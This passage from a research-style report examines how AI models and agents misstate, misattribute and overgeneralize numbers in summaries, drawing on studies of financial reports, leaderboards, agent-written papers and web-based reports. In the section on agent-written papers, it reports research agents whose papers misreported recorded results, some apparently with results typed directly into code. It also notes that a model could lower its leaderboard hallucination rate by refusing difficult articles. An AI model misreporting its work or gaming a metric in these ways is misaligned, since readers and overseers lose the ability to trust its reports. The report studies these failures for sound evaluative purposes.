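Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends mainly on how complex the reasoning is. They distinguish looking up a single cell, comparing one measure across periods, combining two measures, and calculating from three or more. On 300 numbers that financial experts had labelled by hand, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell across these four types from 93.9% to 87.9%, 72.7% and 37.5%, though the last figure comes from only eight numbers. In the main set, only ten numbers were of the most complex type, and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered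 nine of them, Claude Sonnet 4 eight and GPT-4.1 three. Gemini did slightly better on comparisons across periods (94.0%) than on simple lookups (91.8%), so complexity doesn't explain all of its errors.

The published breakdown for Claude Sonnet 4 also contains a mistake. Its accuracy on the four types is 97.0%, 82.6%, 94.1% and 80.0%, which gives about 92% overall, not 95.6%. The 82.6%, for comparisons across periods, looks like the wrong figure because it is far out of line with the model's other results.

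Calculating a hidden number can be hard. In one report, a property fund had bought 90% of a venture for a hidden amount, and the venture had bought a shopping center for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 both took 90% of $62.1 million and answered $55.9 million. But the venture had borrowed much of the purchase price. A table in the report listed an 18.1% ownership share in the property and put the same share of its debt at $7.2 million, which implies a total debt of about $40 million. That leaves about $22 million of equity, and 90% of it is close to the correct answer, $20.2 million. Of these three models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro worked this out.

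A model summarizing that report would not have to do any of this, because the sentence would still contain the $20.2 million. The test is harder than summarizing in this respect but easier in another, because the model is given a sentence that describes exactly what the missing number measures. A model writing a summary has to choose the numbers and write the descriptions itself, and misattributed numbers arise at that step. The accuracies in *FAITH* therefore show how well models read financial tables, but they can't be converted directly into error rates for summaries.

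The way Zhang and colleagues chose the numbers also affects the results. They kept a number only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all agreed that the model could work it out from the context. In the expert-labelled set, this rule would have dropped 24 of the 300 answerable numbers, probably including some of the hardest. It would also have kept 11 numbers that the experts considered unanswerable, or 3.8% of the 287 kept. If the main set has a similar share of unanswerable numbers, some of Claude Sonnet 4's 4.4% error rate may come from questions that can't be answered from the context.

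### Abstracts by 2026 models

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, all much newer than the models in the financial studies. It mostly measures general faithfulness, not the accuracy of quantities. On a five-point scale, human raters scored human-written summaries 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models' summaries for faithfulness and informativeness. The models scored higher on fluency, and GPT-5.4 and Claude also scored higher on coherence.

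Whether people or models score higher can depend on whether the test measures faithfulness to the source or factual accuracy. When automatic checkers could use only the source, human-written lay summaries of science papers scored 0.689, and the models' summaries scored 0.724 to 0.752. When the checkers could also search the web, the human score recovered, because the writers had added correct background that was not in the paper. On the other four collections, of fiction, news, talks and law, the human summaries scored about 0.06 higher than the models' even when the checkers used only the source.

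The evidence about quantities comes from a small exercise. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues gave the five models an unpublished paper that the researchers had written and asked for an abstract of 100 to 200 words. They told the models to keep the quantitative details and not to change the precision or meaning of any quantity. Comparing the abstracts with the paper, they found eight errors in total, with at least one in every abstract.

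Two of the errors involved wrong figures. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that the linguistic analysis used eight metrics, when it used seven. Qwen3.5 wrote that the gap between human and model summaries was widest on one fact-checking method, at 0.08 to 0.13. The paper gives a range of 0.04 to 0.13 across all four methods and no separate range for any of them. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues call Qwen's range fabricated, but both of its endpoints appear in the paper, so a check that only looked for each number there would have missed the error. The 0.13 is the top of the true range, and the 0.08 is the low end of a range for vocabulary diversity.

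Other errors changed what a quantity or comparison meant without changing any digits. Claude correctly gave 0.7 as the threshold for agreement between annotators, but named the statistic as Cohen's kappa instead of Krippendorff's alpha. The two are calculated differently, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean the same thing on both. GPT-5.4 wrote that Claude's summaries came closest to the human ones, when GPT's own had. Gemini 3.1 Pro reversed a finding about models that judge their own summaries, writing that they inflate their scores for informativeness and faithfulness when they mainly inflate those for coherence and conciseness. Kimi-K2.5 added an unsupported claim that GPT and Claude write in nearly identical styles. The remaining two errors were wrong names for a fact-checking method and a type of bias.

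This case study covers only one document, so it can't give an error rate. The team checked the abstracts against their own paper, which they knew better than any outside annotator, so they may have caught errors that other studies would miss. The human-written abstract had fewer chances for error because its only figures were the five datasets and five models. Still, the study shows that leading models from early 2026 could miscount seven metrics and reverse a comparison in a text of under 200 words, even with explicit instructions to preserve quantities.

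### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

Far larger tests exist, but they don't separate numbers from other content. Since 2023, Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-based answering, has ranked models by how often they hallucinate in summaries. Its current leaderboard uses more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine, finance and sport, some at least as long as a short book chapter. About half are complex texts, such as the technical manual for a processor. Vectara asks each model for a concise summary that uses only the article and is at most 20% as long.

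An entailment checker called HHEM, which Vectara also sells, then gives each summary a score from 0 to 1. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count as hallucinations, so a model could lower its rate by refusing to summarize difficult articles. Vectara therefore also publishes the share of articles that each model summarized.

When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were generally higher for long or complex articles.

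These rates measure how many summaries contain at least one error of any kind, so an invented name counts the same as a wrong percentage, and ten errors count the same as one. A model can also do well by leaving numbers out, as GPT-3.5 mostly did with the financial reports. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's leaderboard, but in *FAITH* it recovered only half of the hidden numbers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered more than 90%. Copying a few safe facts into a short summary is apparently much easier than finding a particular number in 19 tables.

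The checker's mistakes also affect the leaderboard's scores. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper on the leaderboard's original version, Tamber, Bao and colleagues acknowledge the limitations of current hallucination detectors. Their alternative, FaithJudge, is an LLM judge that is given hallucinations people have labelled in other summaries of the same article. They report that it agrees with human judgements notably more often than earlier automatic methods do. Like the checker, FaithJudge assesses summaries in general, so a better score from it would not show that the numbers were right.

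### From errors per number to errors per document

Vectara counts faulty summaries, while Cao and colleagues counted faulty numbers. The two can look very different even when they describe the same summaries. If a model gets each number wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that a summary with *n* numbers contains at least one wrong number is

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

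With an error rate of 5% per number and 11 numbers, about the average for the Claude summaries, this gives

$$1 - 0.95^{11} \approx 0.43$$

So a model that gets 95% of its numbers right would still make at least one numerical error in about 43% of its summaries.

| Error rate per number | 6 numbers | 11 numbers | 19 numbers | 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 43% | 62% | 99% |
| 1% | 6% | 10% | 17% | 63% |
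| 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 18% |

A summary's chance of containing an error can depend as much on how many numbers it includes as on the error rate per number. The formula gives a 52% chance of at least one error for Claude 2.0, 37% for Claude 2.1 and 29% for GPT-4, using the error rates and average number counts that Cao and colleagues measured. GPT-4 had a higher error rate per number than Claude 2.1, but used half as many numbers. When Cao and colleagues asked GPT-4 for numbers from both the text and the tables, it used 18.9 per summary. If its error rate had stayed the same, about 67% of those summaries would have contained at least one error.

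Longer documents, such as reports drawn from many sources, can easily contain a hundred numbers, so even a very low error rate per number leaves a substantial chance of at least one mistake. Raters found only one wrong number in the *ScientistCrew* papers, but that meant one paper in five contained an error.

The 43% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is a simplification. A model that misreads the scale of a table may get every number from that table wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer summaries. At an error rate of 5% per number and 11 numbers per summary, there are 0.55 errors per summary on average, however they are distributed. If the errors are as concentrated as possible, 5% of summaries have all 11 numbers wrong and the rest have none. If no summary has more than one error, 55% of summaries have one. The true share of summaries with an error is probably somewhat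 lower than 43% if errors tend to occur together.

The same formula can turn a rate per summary into a rate per number. HHEM flagged 13.6% of Gemini 3 Pro's summaries. If all of those summaries contained a wrong number, no others did, and each summary had 11 numbers, the error rate per number would be about 1.3%. This is only an illustration, since none of these assumptions is likely to hold exactly. To keep wrong numbers out of 95% of summaries with 11 numbers, a model could get no more than about 1 number in 215 wrong.

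## What happens to numbers in reports drawn from many sources?

In summaries of single company reports, the most common numerical mistake was to attach a correct figure to the wrong item or year. This mistake is easier to make with more sources, because the same number can appear in several places with different meanings. Suppose a model is reviewing three trials of migraine drugs. In trial A, the median patient had 6 migraine days over 12 weeks. In trial B, patients had a mean of 6 migraine days a month. In trial C, 6% of patients dropped out. The model can confuse these figures and, for example, report trial A's result as a monthly mean.

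The model also has to cite the right report. "The median patient had 6 migraine days over 12 weeks" agrees with trial A, but if the model cites trial B, a reader who checks the citation will find a 6 that means something else. In a report with citations, a quantitative claim has to agree with the source it cites, not just with another source the model read.

### Papers written by AI research agents

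AI research agents face this problem on a large scale. These models work through long tasks on their own, writing code, running experiments and writing up the results. Their sources are their own result files, which can hold thousands of numbers from many runs. *Beyond fabrication*, published in October 2026, examines papers from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Two agents came from OpenAI (astra-6 and sol-5.6), four from Anthropic (opus-5.5, opus-5, opus-4.8 and fable-5), and three ran on openly available models (deepseek-v4-pro, kimi-k3 and glm-5.3).

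The benchmark's LLM judge, GPT-6-Astra, assessed each of the 135 papers four times, and 21 papers passed its check for research integrity. Most of the failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. The described method did not match the code in 52% of the checks on that point, and the reported numbers did not match the recorded results in 38%. Signs of outright cheating, such as results typed directly into the code, appeared in about 1%. In a typical failure, a paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320. But the pass rate depends heavily on the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 and GPT-6-Astra passed 6.

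A failed check doesn't show where a wrong number came from, so two members of the research team labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, they traced 158 to a result that matched the paper's description. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as values for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and the remaining 6 didn't appear anywhere. So 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers were misattributed. The sample was not fully random, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%.

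The agents may not have invented any of the six missing numbers. Some came from earlier literature, and the agents seem to have calculated others while writing, without saving the results.

The misattributed numbers followed several patterns:

| What the paper reports | What the value is in the agent's files |
|---|---|
| A relative error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation (0.0453) of the error in a different run |
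| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The fidelity of the baseline it was meant to beat |
| A mean relative error over three runs | The error of a single run, or the absolute error |
| An error of 0.144 for the control | The error (0.1437) of another arm of the experiment |
| An overhead multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum circuit | A log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |
| A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A setting in a training configuration |

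Some of these matches are more convincing than others. An agent could easily copy 0.9992 from the wrong row of results. An agent seems less likely to turn 1.57 seconds into a multiplier, so that match may be a coincidence.

In files this large, wrong numbers often match something by coincidence. The researchers shifted numbers from the papers by seven units in the last decimal place, which made them wrong, and 88% still matched something in the agent's files. At that rate, about 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers would probably have turned up in the files even if the agents had invented them all, and the annotators found 47. The count alone therefore can't show that the agents copied real results to the wrong place. The individual cases are better evidence, because the researchers trace most patterns to closely related results and attribute only "a few cases" to unrelated lines. But they don't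 give a count for each pattern, so the share of true copying errors remains uncertain.

### Tracing a number to the right result

A presence check accepts any number that occurs somewhere in the files, so *Beyond fabrication* introduces a checker that also looks at the surrounding words. This checker follows fixed rules and uses no language model.

The checker first collects the numbers in the paper that have a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It skips whole numbers, since most are counts or years. It stores each number with its context, which is the nearby text or, in a table, the row label, column heading and caption.

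It then lists every number in the agent's result files with its label, such as a column heading and file name. It ignores the agent's notes, code and drafts, because numbers there may not have come from an experiment.

For each number in the paper, the checker finds all the entries that round to it at the precision the paper uses, which is all a presence check would do. For example, an entry of 0.87487 matches 0.8749, and 0.0804 matches 8.04%.

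The next step is to score how well each matching entry fits the context. If *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* is the set of words in the entry's label, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The numerator is the number of words shared by the paper's text around a number and an entry's label. The denominator lowers the score of long, generic labels that would overlap with almost anything. Suppose the paper has nine relevant words around the number and the label has four. If they share three words, there are ten different words between them and the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32. If they share only one, there are twelve different words and the score is about 0.10. The checker keeps the best-scoring entry if its score is at least 0.12. It leaves out entries from bulk data, such as very long lists of raw values.

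A good score can still be luck if the files contain many similar results with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which have the same context but a slightly different value. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out the number itself. The checker then calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that score at least as high as the real number}}{1 + \text{number of decoys}}$$

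and certifies the number only if *p* is 0.1 or less. With ten decoys, the real number has to beat all of them, which gives 1/11, or about 0.09. A single tie would give 2/11, or about 0.18.

In one paper, an agent reported that a measure of quantum entanglement rose to 0.8749 bits. That number matched two entries. The better match, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. The encoder result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries. The best match, the training setting, scored 0.11, just under the threshold, so the checker did not certify the result. The annotators agreed with both decisions.

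Across all the labelled numbers, the checker certified 85, of which the annotators had traced 78 to the right result, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). The researchers fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, so they could not have tuned them to the labels. The presence check, by contrast, accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample.

The context score and the decoys catch different mistakes. On the labelled numbers, the context score raised precision from 77% to 92%, and adding the decoys did not raise it further. But when the researchers gave the checker deliberately wrong values, it accepted 18.9% of them with the context score alone and 1.3% with the decoys added. The decoys would therefore matter most for an agent that invented numbers.

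### Numbers the checker can't verify

The checker is precise because it certifies so little. It would verify only about 23% of the numbers in a typical set of these papers. Annotators traced most of the uncertified numbers to the right result (57% in one sample and 72% in the other), so treating "not verified" as "false" would be wrong more often than right.

The misses had causes unrelated to whether the paper is right. Most often, a log line or an entry with a vague label outscored the correct entry. In a sentence that reports several results, the words about the other results reduce the overlap and push the score below the threshold. In a dense grid of similar results, a decoy can match as well as the real number.

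A language model can read past such problems. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' instructions, the text around each number and the three best-matching entries. It recognised far more of the correct numbers than the checker did, but it also accepted almost three times as many unsupported ones:

| Method | Correct numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
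| Presence check | 100% | 94% |
| Checker | 49% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 36% |

About nine in ten of the numbers the checker accepted were correct, and the rate was similar for Claude, which accepted more wrong numbers but also many more correct ones. Claude's extra mistakes matter more to someone looking for errors, because it accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. Of the 129 numbers not used for tuning, the checker and Claude both accepted 52, and 51 of those were correct.

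The researchers also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 papers, without human labels. On average it certified 76% of the numbers in astra-6's papers and 63% in sol-5.6's, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. *Beyond fabrication* attributes this gap to how traceable the agents' numbers are, arguing that the checker finds correct numbers equally well for all of them. That is doubtful, because the checker certifies only about a third of correct numbers overall but must have found at least 70% of astra-6's to certify 76% of that agent's numbers at the checker's usual precision. So some of the gap is probably due to clearer labels in the OpenAI agents' files.

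The judge rated Opus-5.5's integrity almost as highly as sol-5.6's, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus-5.5's numbers. The judge makes only two or three number checks per paper, so it may have checked only headline results that were right. The low certification rate doesn't show that the other numbers were wrong.

### Unsupported claims in reports built from web pages

An agent's own result files have fixed labels, whereas reports based on web pages draw on ordinary prose. Studies of these reports mostly count claims of every kind, so their error rates can't be treated as error rates for numbers.

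The most widely seen reports of this kind are Google's AI Overviews, short answers that a version of Gemini writes above the search results, with links to sources. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending US searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They used Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning to split the overviews into single claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages.

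Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support: 7.0% were not mentioned on any cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and 1.4% had cited pages that contradicted one another. Two people rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts and agreed with 98.

The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because Xu and colleagues didn't collect posts and videos from social media, so Grok could not find support there. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. In the Climate category, which consists largely of weather searches, only 48% of claims had support, but temperatures and rain forecasts had often changed by the time the researchers saved the cited pages. The error rate is therefore least reliable for the category with the most obviously numerical claims.

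The errors also cluster in some of the overviews. The overviews averaged about 13 claims each, and 58% had at least one unsupported claim. If errors were independent, about 78% of overviews of that average length would have one. Differences in length probably explain only part of this gap.

Deep research systems write long reports, often by passing information between several agents. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) trace an error to the agent that introduced it. They take a sentence from the final report that its citations don't support and compare it with the material the orchestrator received. If that material doesn't support the sentence, the orchestrator hallucinated. If it does, they check whether the material had citations and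 whether the orchestrator carried them over. If the orchestrator made no mistake, they move back to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeat the test.

GPT-5 mini makes these judgments. On 50 sentences that people had also labelled, it chose the same label 76% of the time, so the results are approximate. Hirsch and colleagues applied the method to reports by three open-source systems on 20 questions:

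| System | Main models | Claims supported by their citations | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | GPT-5.2, Nemotron Nano 30B | 58.7% | 84.7% | 31% |
| MS-Agent | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | 28.5% | 52.6% | 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | gpt-oss-20b | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Most of the errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were missing or incomplete citations, so the claims may still have matched something the system had read. MS-Agent, for instance, sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers could not open.

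Agents that summarized one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. MS-Agent's one-page summaries had mistakes in 0.9% of the sampled sentences and TrajectoryKit's in 14.9%. AI-Q's search answers, which combine several pages, had mistakes in 62.0%. Different models wrote the summaries and answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of this large gap comes from combining pages.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, had experts check claims from deep research reports by OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The experts compared the claims with the wider scientific literature, not just the cited sources, so the study measures factuality rather than faithfulness. Excluding errors that the researchers had planted, 27.0% of the claims in the test set lacked support. This is probably higher than the rate across all claims in the reports, because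 the researchers oversampled claims that an automatic checker had flagged.

PhD-level specialists also struggled, correctly judging only 60.8% of the 143 test claims with known answers when working alone, even though the reports were in their own fields. Because 120 of those claims contained planted errors, an expert who rejected every claim would have scored 84%.

### How numbers go wrong in these reports

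None of these studies gives a separate error rate for numbers in web-based reports, but their examples show familiar mistakes. Huang and colleagues found a claim in a real report that attaches a correct number to the wrong quantity. The claim gives a correlation of 0.798 between engagement and positive emotions such as hope and enjoyment, and adds that negative emotions reduced participation. The source study reported 0.798 for all achievement emotions together and did not separate positive from negative.

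Huang and colleagues class misstated numerical results as analysis errors, along with results credited to the wrong experimental setup. They planted one such error in a sentence about antibiotic resistance genes in soil, changing "about one" gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one in every 300. The altered sentence reads just as naturally, but more than triples the apparent prevalence. The original sentence gave a range of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ gene copies for each copy of a standard bacterial marker gene, but summarized it using only the top of the range, one per 1,000, when the bottom is one per 100,000.

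In other cases, the number comes from one source but the citation names another. An AI-Q researcher wrote that infrastructure made up roughly 6–7% of the assets of large public pension investors and about 9% for public pension reserve funds, citing an OECD report. According to Hirsch and colleagues, the figures came from other documents, and the OECD report did not support them. The orchestrator copied the figures and the citation into the final report. Its sentence matched the researcher's note, so checking the orchestrator alone would have missed the error.

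A citation can also support only part of a sentence. Another AI-Q researcher reported that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, or roughly 0.5% of its annual fee income. The cited press release gave the $1 billion but not the percentage, which came from other pages. A reader who found the first number there would have good reason to trust the second. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator made worse errors, repeatedly inventing precise statistics and attaching them to real sources that did not contain them.

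Some checks are too lenient to catch a number from the wrong period. One AI Overview said the 2026 Oscars were "scheduled to end" around 10:30 p.m. One cited page gave that time for the 2025 ceremony, and another gave the usual length as three and a half hours. Xu and colleagues cite this claim as an example of vague support, which they count as support. An estimate based on the usual length would be reasonable, but "scheduled" implies that the time had been announced. The 89% of claims that passed can therefore include misattributed numbers.

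The VeriCite taxonomy of citation errors, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, sorts such mistakes in more detail. Its "Numeric Error" category covers changes to a key value, for example from 30% to 50%. Other categories cover reversed findings, changed names or other details, garbled technical terms, claims that are too broad or too narrow, partial evidence, no evidence, and anything else. The dataset has 85 numeric errors among 1,453 citations, but this is not a natural error rate because the team deliberately wrote or selected most of the errors.

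Liu and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Qwen-3.5, to name the type of error. The models did well on changed numbers, with F1 scores of 0.73 to 0.87 when reasoning was switched on. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Scores were much lower for changed names and details (0.39 to 0.55), claims that were too broad (0.28 to 0.53) and partial evidence (0.19 to 0.43). The models usually noticed that something was wrong but chose the wrong label. Misattributed numbers probably belong with these harder categories because their digits are right, so the high scores for changed numbers may not apply to them. The PwC sentence, for instance, would count as partial evidence.

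People made such mistakes long before language models did. Liu and colleagues cite a review of medical journals that estimated a total error rate of 25.4% in how articles described the work they cited, counting all kinds of claims, not just numbers. In one published example of a numeric error, the source reported that early deaths and loss to follow-up together averaged 23% among HIV patients in a region. The citing paper gave 32%, apparently swapping the digits, and described the whole figure as loss to follow-up. VeriCite gives each citation a single label, so correcting the 32% to 23% would remove the recorded error but leave the figure attached to the wrong quantity.

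## Do models preserve "some", "most" and the limits of a study?

A restatement can also distort a claim that contains no figures. Changing "some patients" to "most patients" alters the quantifier, the word for how much of a group a claim covers. Reporting a result in adults over 65 as a result in adults omits the study's age limit.

### How much "some", "most" and "few" cover

In logic, a quantifier relates two sets, such as the patients in a trial and the people who improved.

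| Sentence | True if |
|---|---|
| All patients improved | Every patient improved |
| Most patients improved | More than half improved |
| Many patients improved | The number who improved is above some limit |
| Few patients improved | The number who improved is below some limit |
| Some patients improved | At least one improved |
| No patients improved | Nobody improved |

What counts as "many" or "few" depends on the context, as *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) explains. If 10% of voters support a party, few voters support it, but nobody would write that "few" patients in a drug trial had a heart attack if 10% did. "Some" is ambiguous because "some patients improved" is logically true even if they all did, but readers often take it to mean "some but not all".

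"Most" means more than half, but doesn't specify how much more. A median of 10% doesn't support "most respondents answered 10% or more", because the share who did could be exactly half. A restatement can safely weaken "most" to "some", since whatever is true of most patients is true of some, but it can't faithfully strengthen "some" to "most".

Li, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Pragmatic Reasoning Unlocks Quantifier Semantics for Foundation Models*, measured how people use these words. They collected 744 Wikipedia sentences containing percentages and had three annotators replace a percentage in each with one of 15 quantifiers. The resulting dataset, QuRe, shows which percentages each word stood for:

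| Quantifier | Average percentage | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.5% | ± 8.7 |
| Generally | 73.0% | ± 20.5 |
| Most | 68.7% | ± 19.3 |
| Some | 22.5% | ± 18.5 |
| Few | 7.4% | ± 8.7 |
| None | 0.4% | ± 0.7 |

The annotators often chose different words for the same sentence, and their agreement score was only 0.37 out of 1. They also used "all" for shares well below 100%, even though "all" logically means 100%. Context also mattered. When Li and colleagues asked 25 other people what "few" means without showing them a Wikipedia sentence, the common answers were 10% to 30%, well above the 7.4% average for "few" in the Wikipedia sentences.

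Replacing "58%" with "most" is accurate, but many readers will picture a figure nearer 70%. If another model then turns "most" back into a number, it can't recover the original figure from that word alone.

### Two tests from 2023

Li and colleagues also tested whether models could make that guess. They used entailment checkers, models trained to judge whether one text supports another. In the simplest version, the checker scores how well "Some kites are made of plastic" supports "10% of kites are made of plastic", "20% of kites are made of plastic" and so on. The best-supported range was 80% to 100%, far too high for "some".

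Their alternative, PRESQUE, reverses the question. It scores how well each percentage supports the word, as a speaker who knew the percentage would have to judge, and weights the result by how common that percentage is:

$$L(p \mid q) \propto S(q \mid p)\,P(p)$$

Here *p* is the percentage, *q* the quantifier, *S* the score for the imagined speaker and *P*(*p*) the weight. For the kites, the formula gave a range of 10% to 50%. Li and colleagues report a 20% relative improvement on QuRe in how well the predicted range overlapped the right one. The method's top guess fell in the right range only 25.1% of the time, against 24.0% for the simple version and 7.9% for random guessing. The checker was RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, so these scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

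Gupta (2023), in *Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models*, instead examined how quantifiers affect a model's next-word predictions. An earlier study by Michaelov and Bergen had compared pairs such as "Few postmen carry mail" and "Few postmen carry oil". A model passed if it gave "oil" a higher probability than "mail" after "few", and larger models did worse. Gupta removed the quantifiers, recalculated the scores and got almost the same graph. The word "few" had therefore barely affected the results, which mainly reflected how strongly models associate postmen with mail.

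Gupta's own test keeps the final word fixed and adds a quantifier at the start. "Mail" should become more likely when "Postmen carry" becomes "Most postmen carry", and less likely when it becomes "Few postmen carry". Across models from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, larger models did better with "few" but worse with "most", a decline known as inverse scaling. Accuracy was mostly between 50% and 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

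The result for "most" may have another explanation. "Postmen carry mail" is a generic, an unquantified claim about a whole category, and it already implies that carrying mail is normal for postmen. Adding "most" arguably weakens the claim, so a model that interprets both sentences correctly could reasonably assign "mail" no higher a probability with "most" than without it.

Later work found that models do distinguish quantifiers by strength. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (Abassy, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on generics with "all", "most" or "some" placed in front. "All" fitted best for properties that nearly every member of a category has, and "some" for the rarest. These tests all use isolated sentences, though, and nobody appears to have counted how often a summary turns "some" into "most".

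### Broadened conclusions in science summaries

There is much better evidence on summaries that drop the quantifier altogether. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Of the summaries, 4,300 covered the abstracts of 100 medical papers and 100 papers in journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, and the other 600 covered full medical articles.

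Two experts coded each text as "generalized" if at least one statement of its results took any of these forms:

- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- a claim in the present tense, such as "the treatment reduces pain" where the paper wrote "reduced";
- a recommendation, such as "doctors should offer the treatment", where the paper only described a result.

A third researcher, who did not know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them again. Agreement scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

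A trial found that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. In one of the summaries, LLaMA 3.3 70B called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in this group. It left out the dose, the period, the placebo comparison and the result for body mass index.

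Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee subtracted those 20 from the number of generalized summaries to get each model's overall rate of overgeneralization:

| Model | Plain request | Asked to work step by step | Asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69% | 56% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45% | 55% | 60% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 31% | Not tested | Not tested |
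| GPT-4 Turbo | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| DeepSeek | 26% | 48% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 17% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 19% | 4% |
| Claude 2 | −1% | Not tested | Not tested |

The often-quoted range of 26% to 73% covers only DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B. If anything, the subtraction understates the problem. Given the plain request, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 80 abstracts (89%) that had no generalized conclusion. All ten models now have successors.

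The coding depends heavily on tense because Peters and Chin-Yee define generics as present-tense claims. They break the results down by type for the four oldest models, and in all eight conditions the number of newly generalized summaries equals the number that moved from past to present tense. A summary that kept every detail of a trial but used "reduces" would therefore count as overgeneralized, while "the drug reduced blood sugar" would pass even with no dose, group or period. The rates don't directly count how often summaries drop a study's limits, though the wording they measure often accompanies such losses.

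### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

For the full medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had expert summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries were significantly more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions, but the expert summaries were not. The odds of containing such conclusions were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

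The paper's abstract words this as "nearly five times more likely", which is a mistake of the kind this report is about. Odds are not the same as probability. If 20 of 100 expert summaries contain a generalized conclusion, the probability is 20%, but the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of about 1.21 for the models. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds:

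$$\frac{1.21}{1 + 1.21} \approx 0.55$$

So 55% of the models' summaries would contain a generalized conclusion, which is 2.7 times as many as the experts', not five times. The confidence interval would run from 43% to 66%. How far the two measures differ depends on the starting rate:

| Expert summaries with a generalized conclusion | Model summaries, at an odds ratio of 4.85 | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
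| 2% | 9% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 55% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 83% | 1.7 |

An odds ratio is close to "times as likely" only when the event is rare in both groups, and generalized conclusions are not rare. The paper makes the same mistake with LLaMA 3.3, describing its summaries as 39 times as likely as the abstracts to contain a generalized conclusion. With the plain request, 89% of the summaries and 20% of the abstracts contained one, so the summaries were about 4.5 times as likely to do so.

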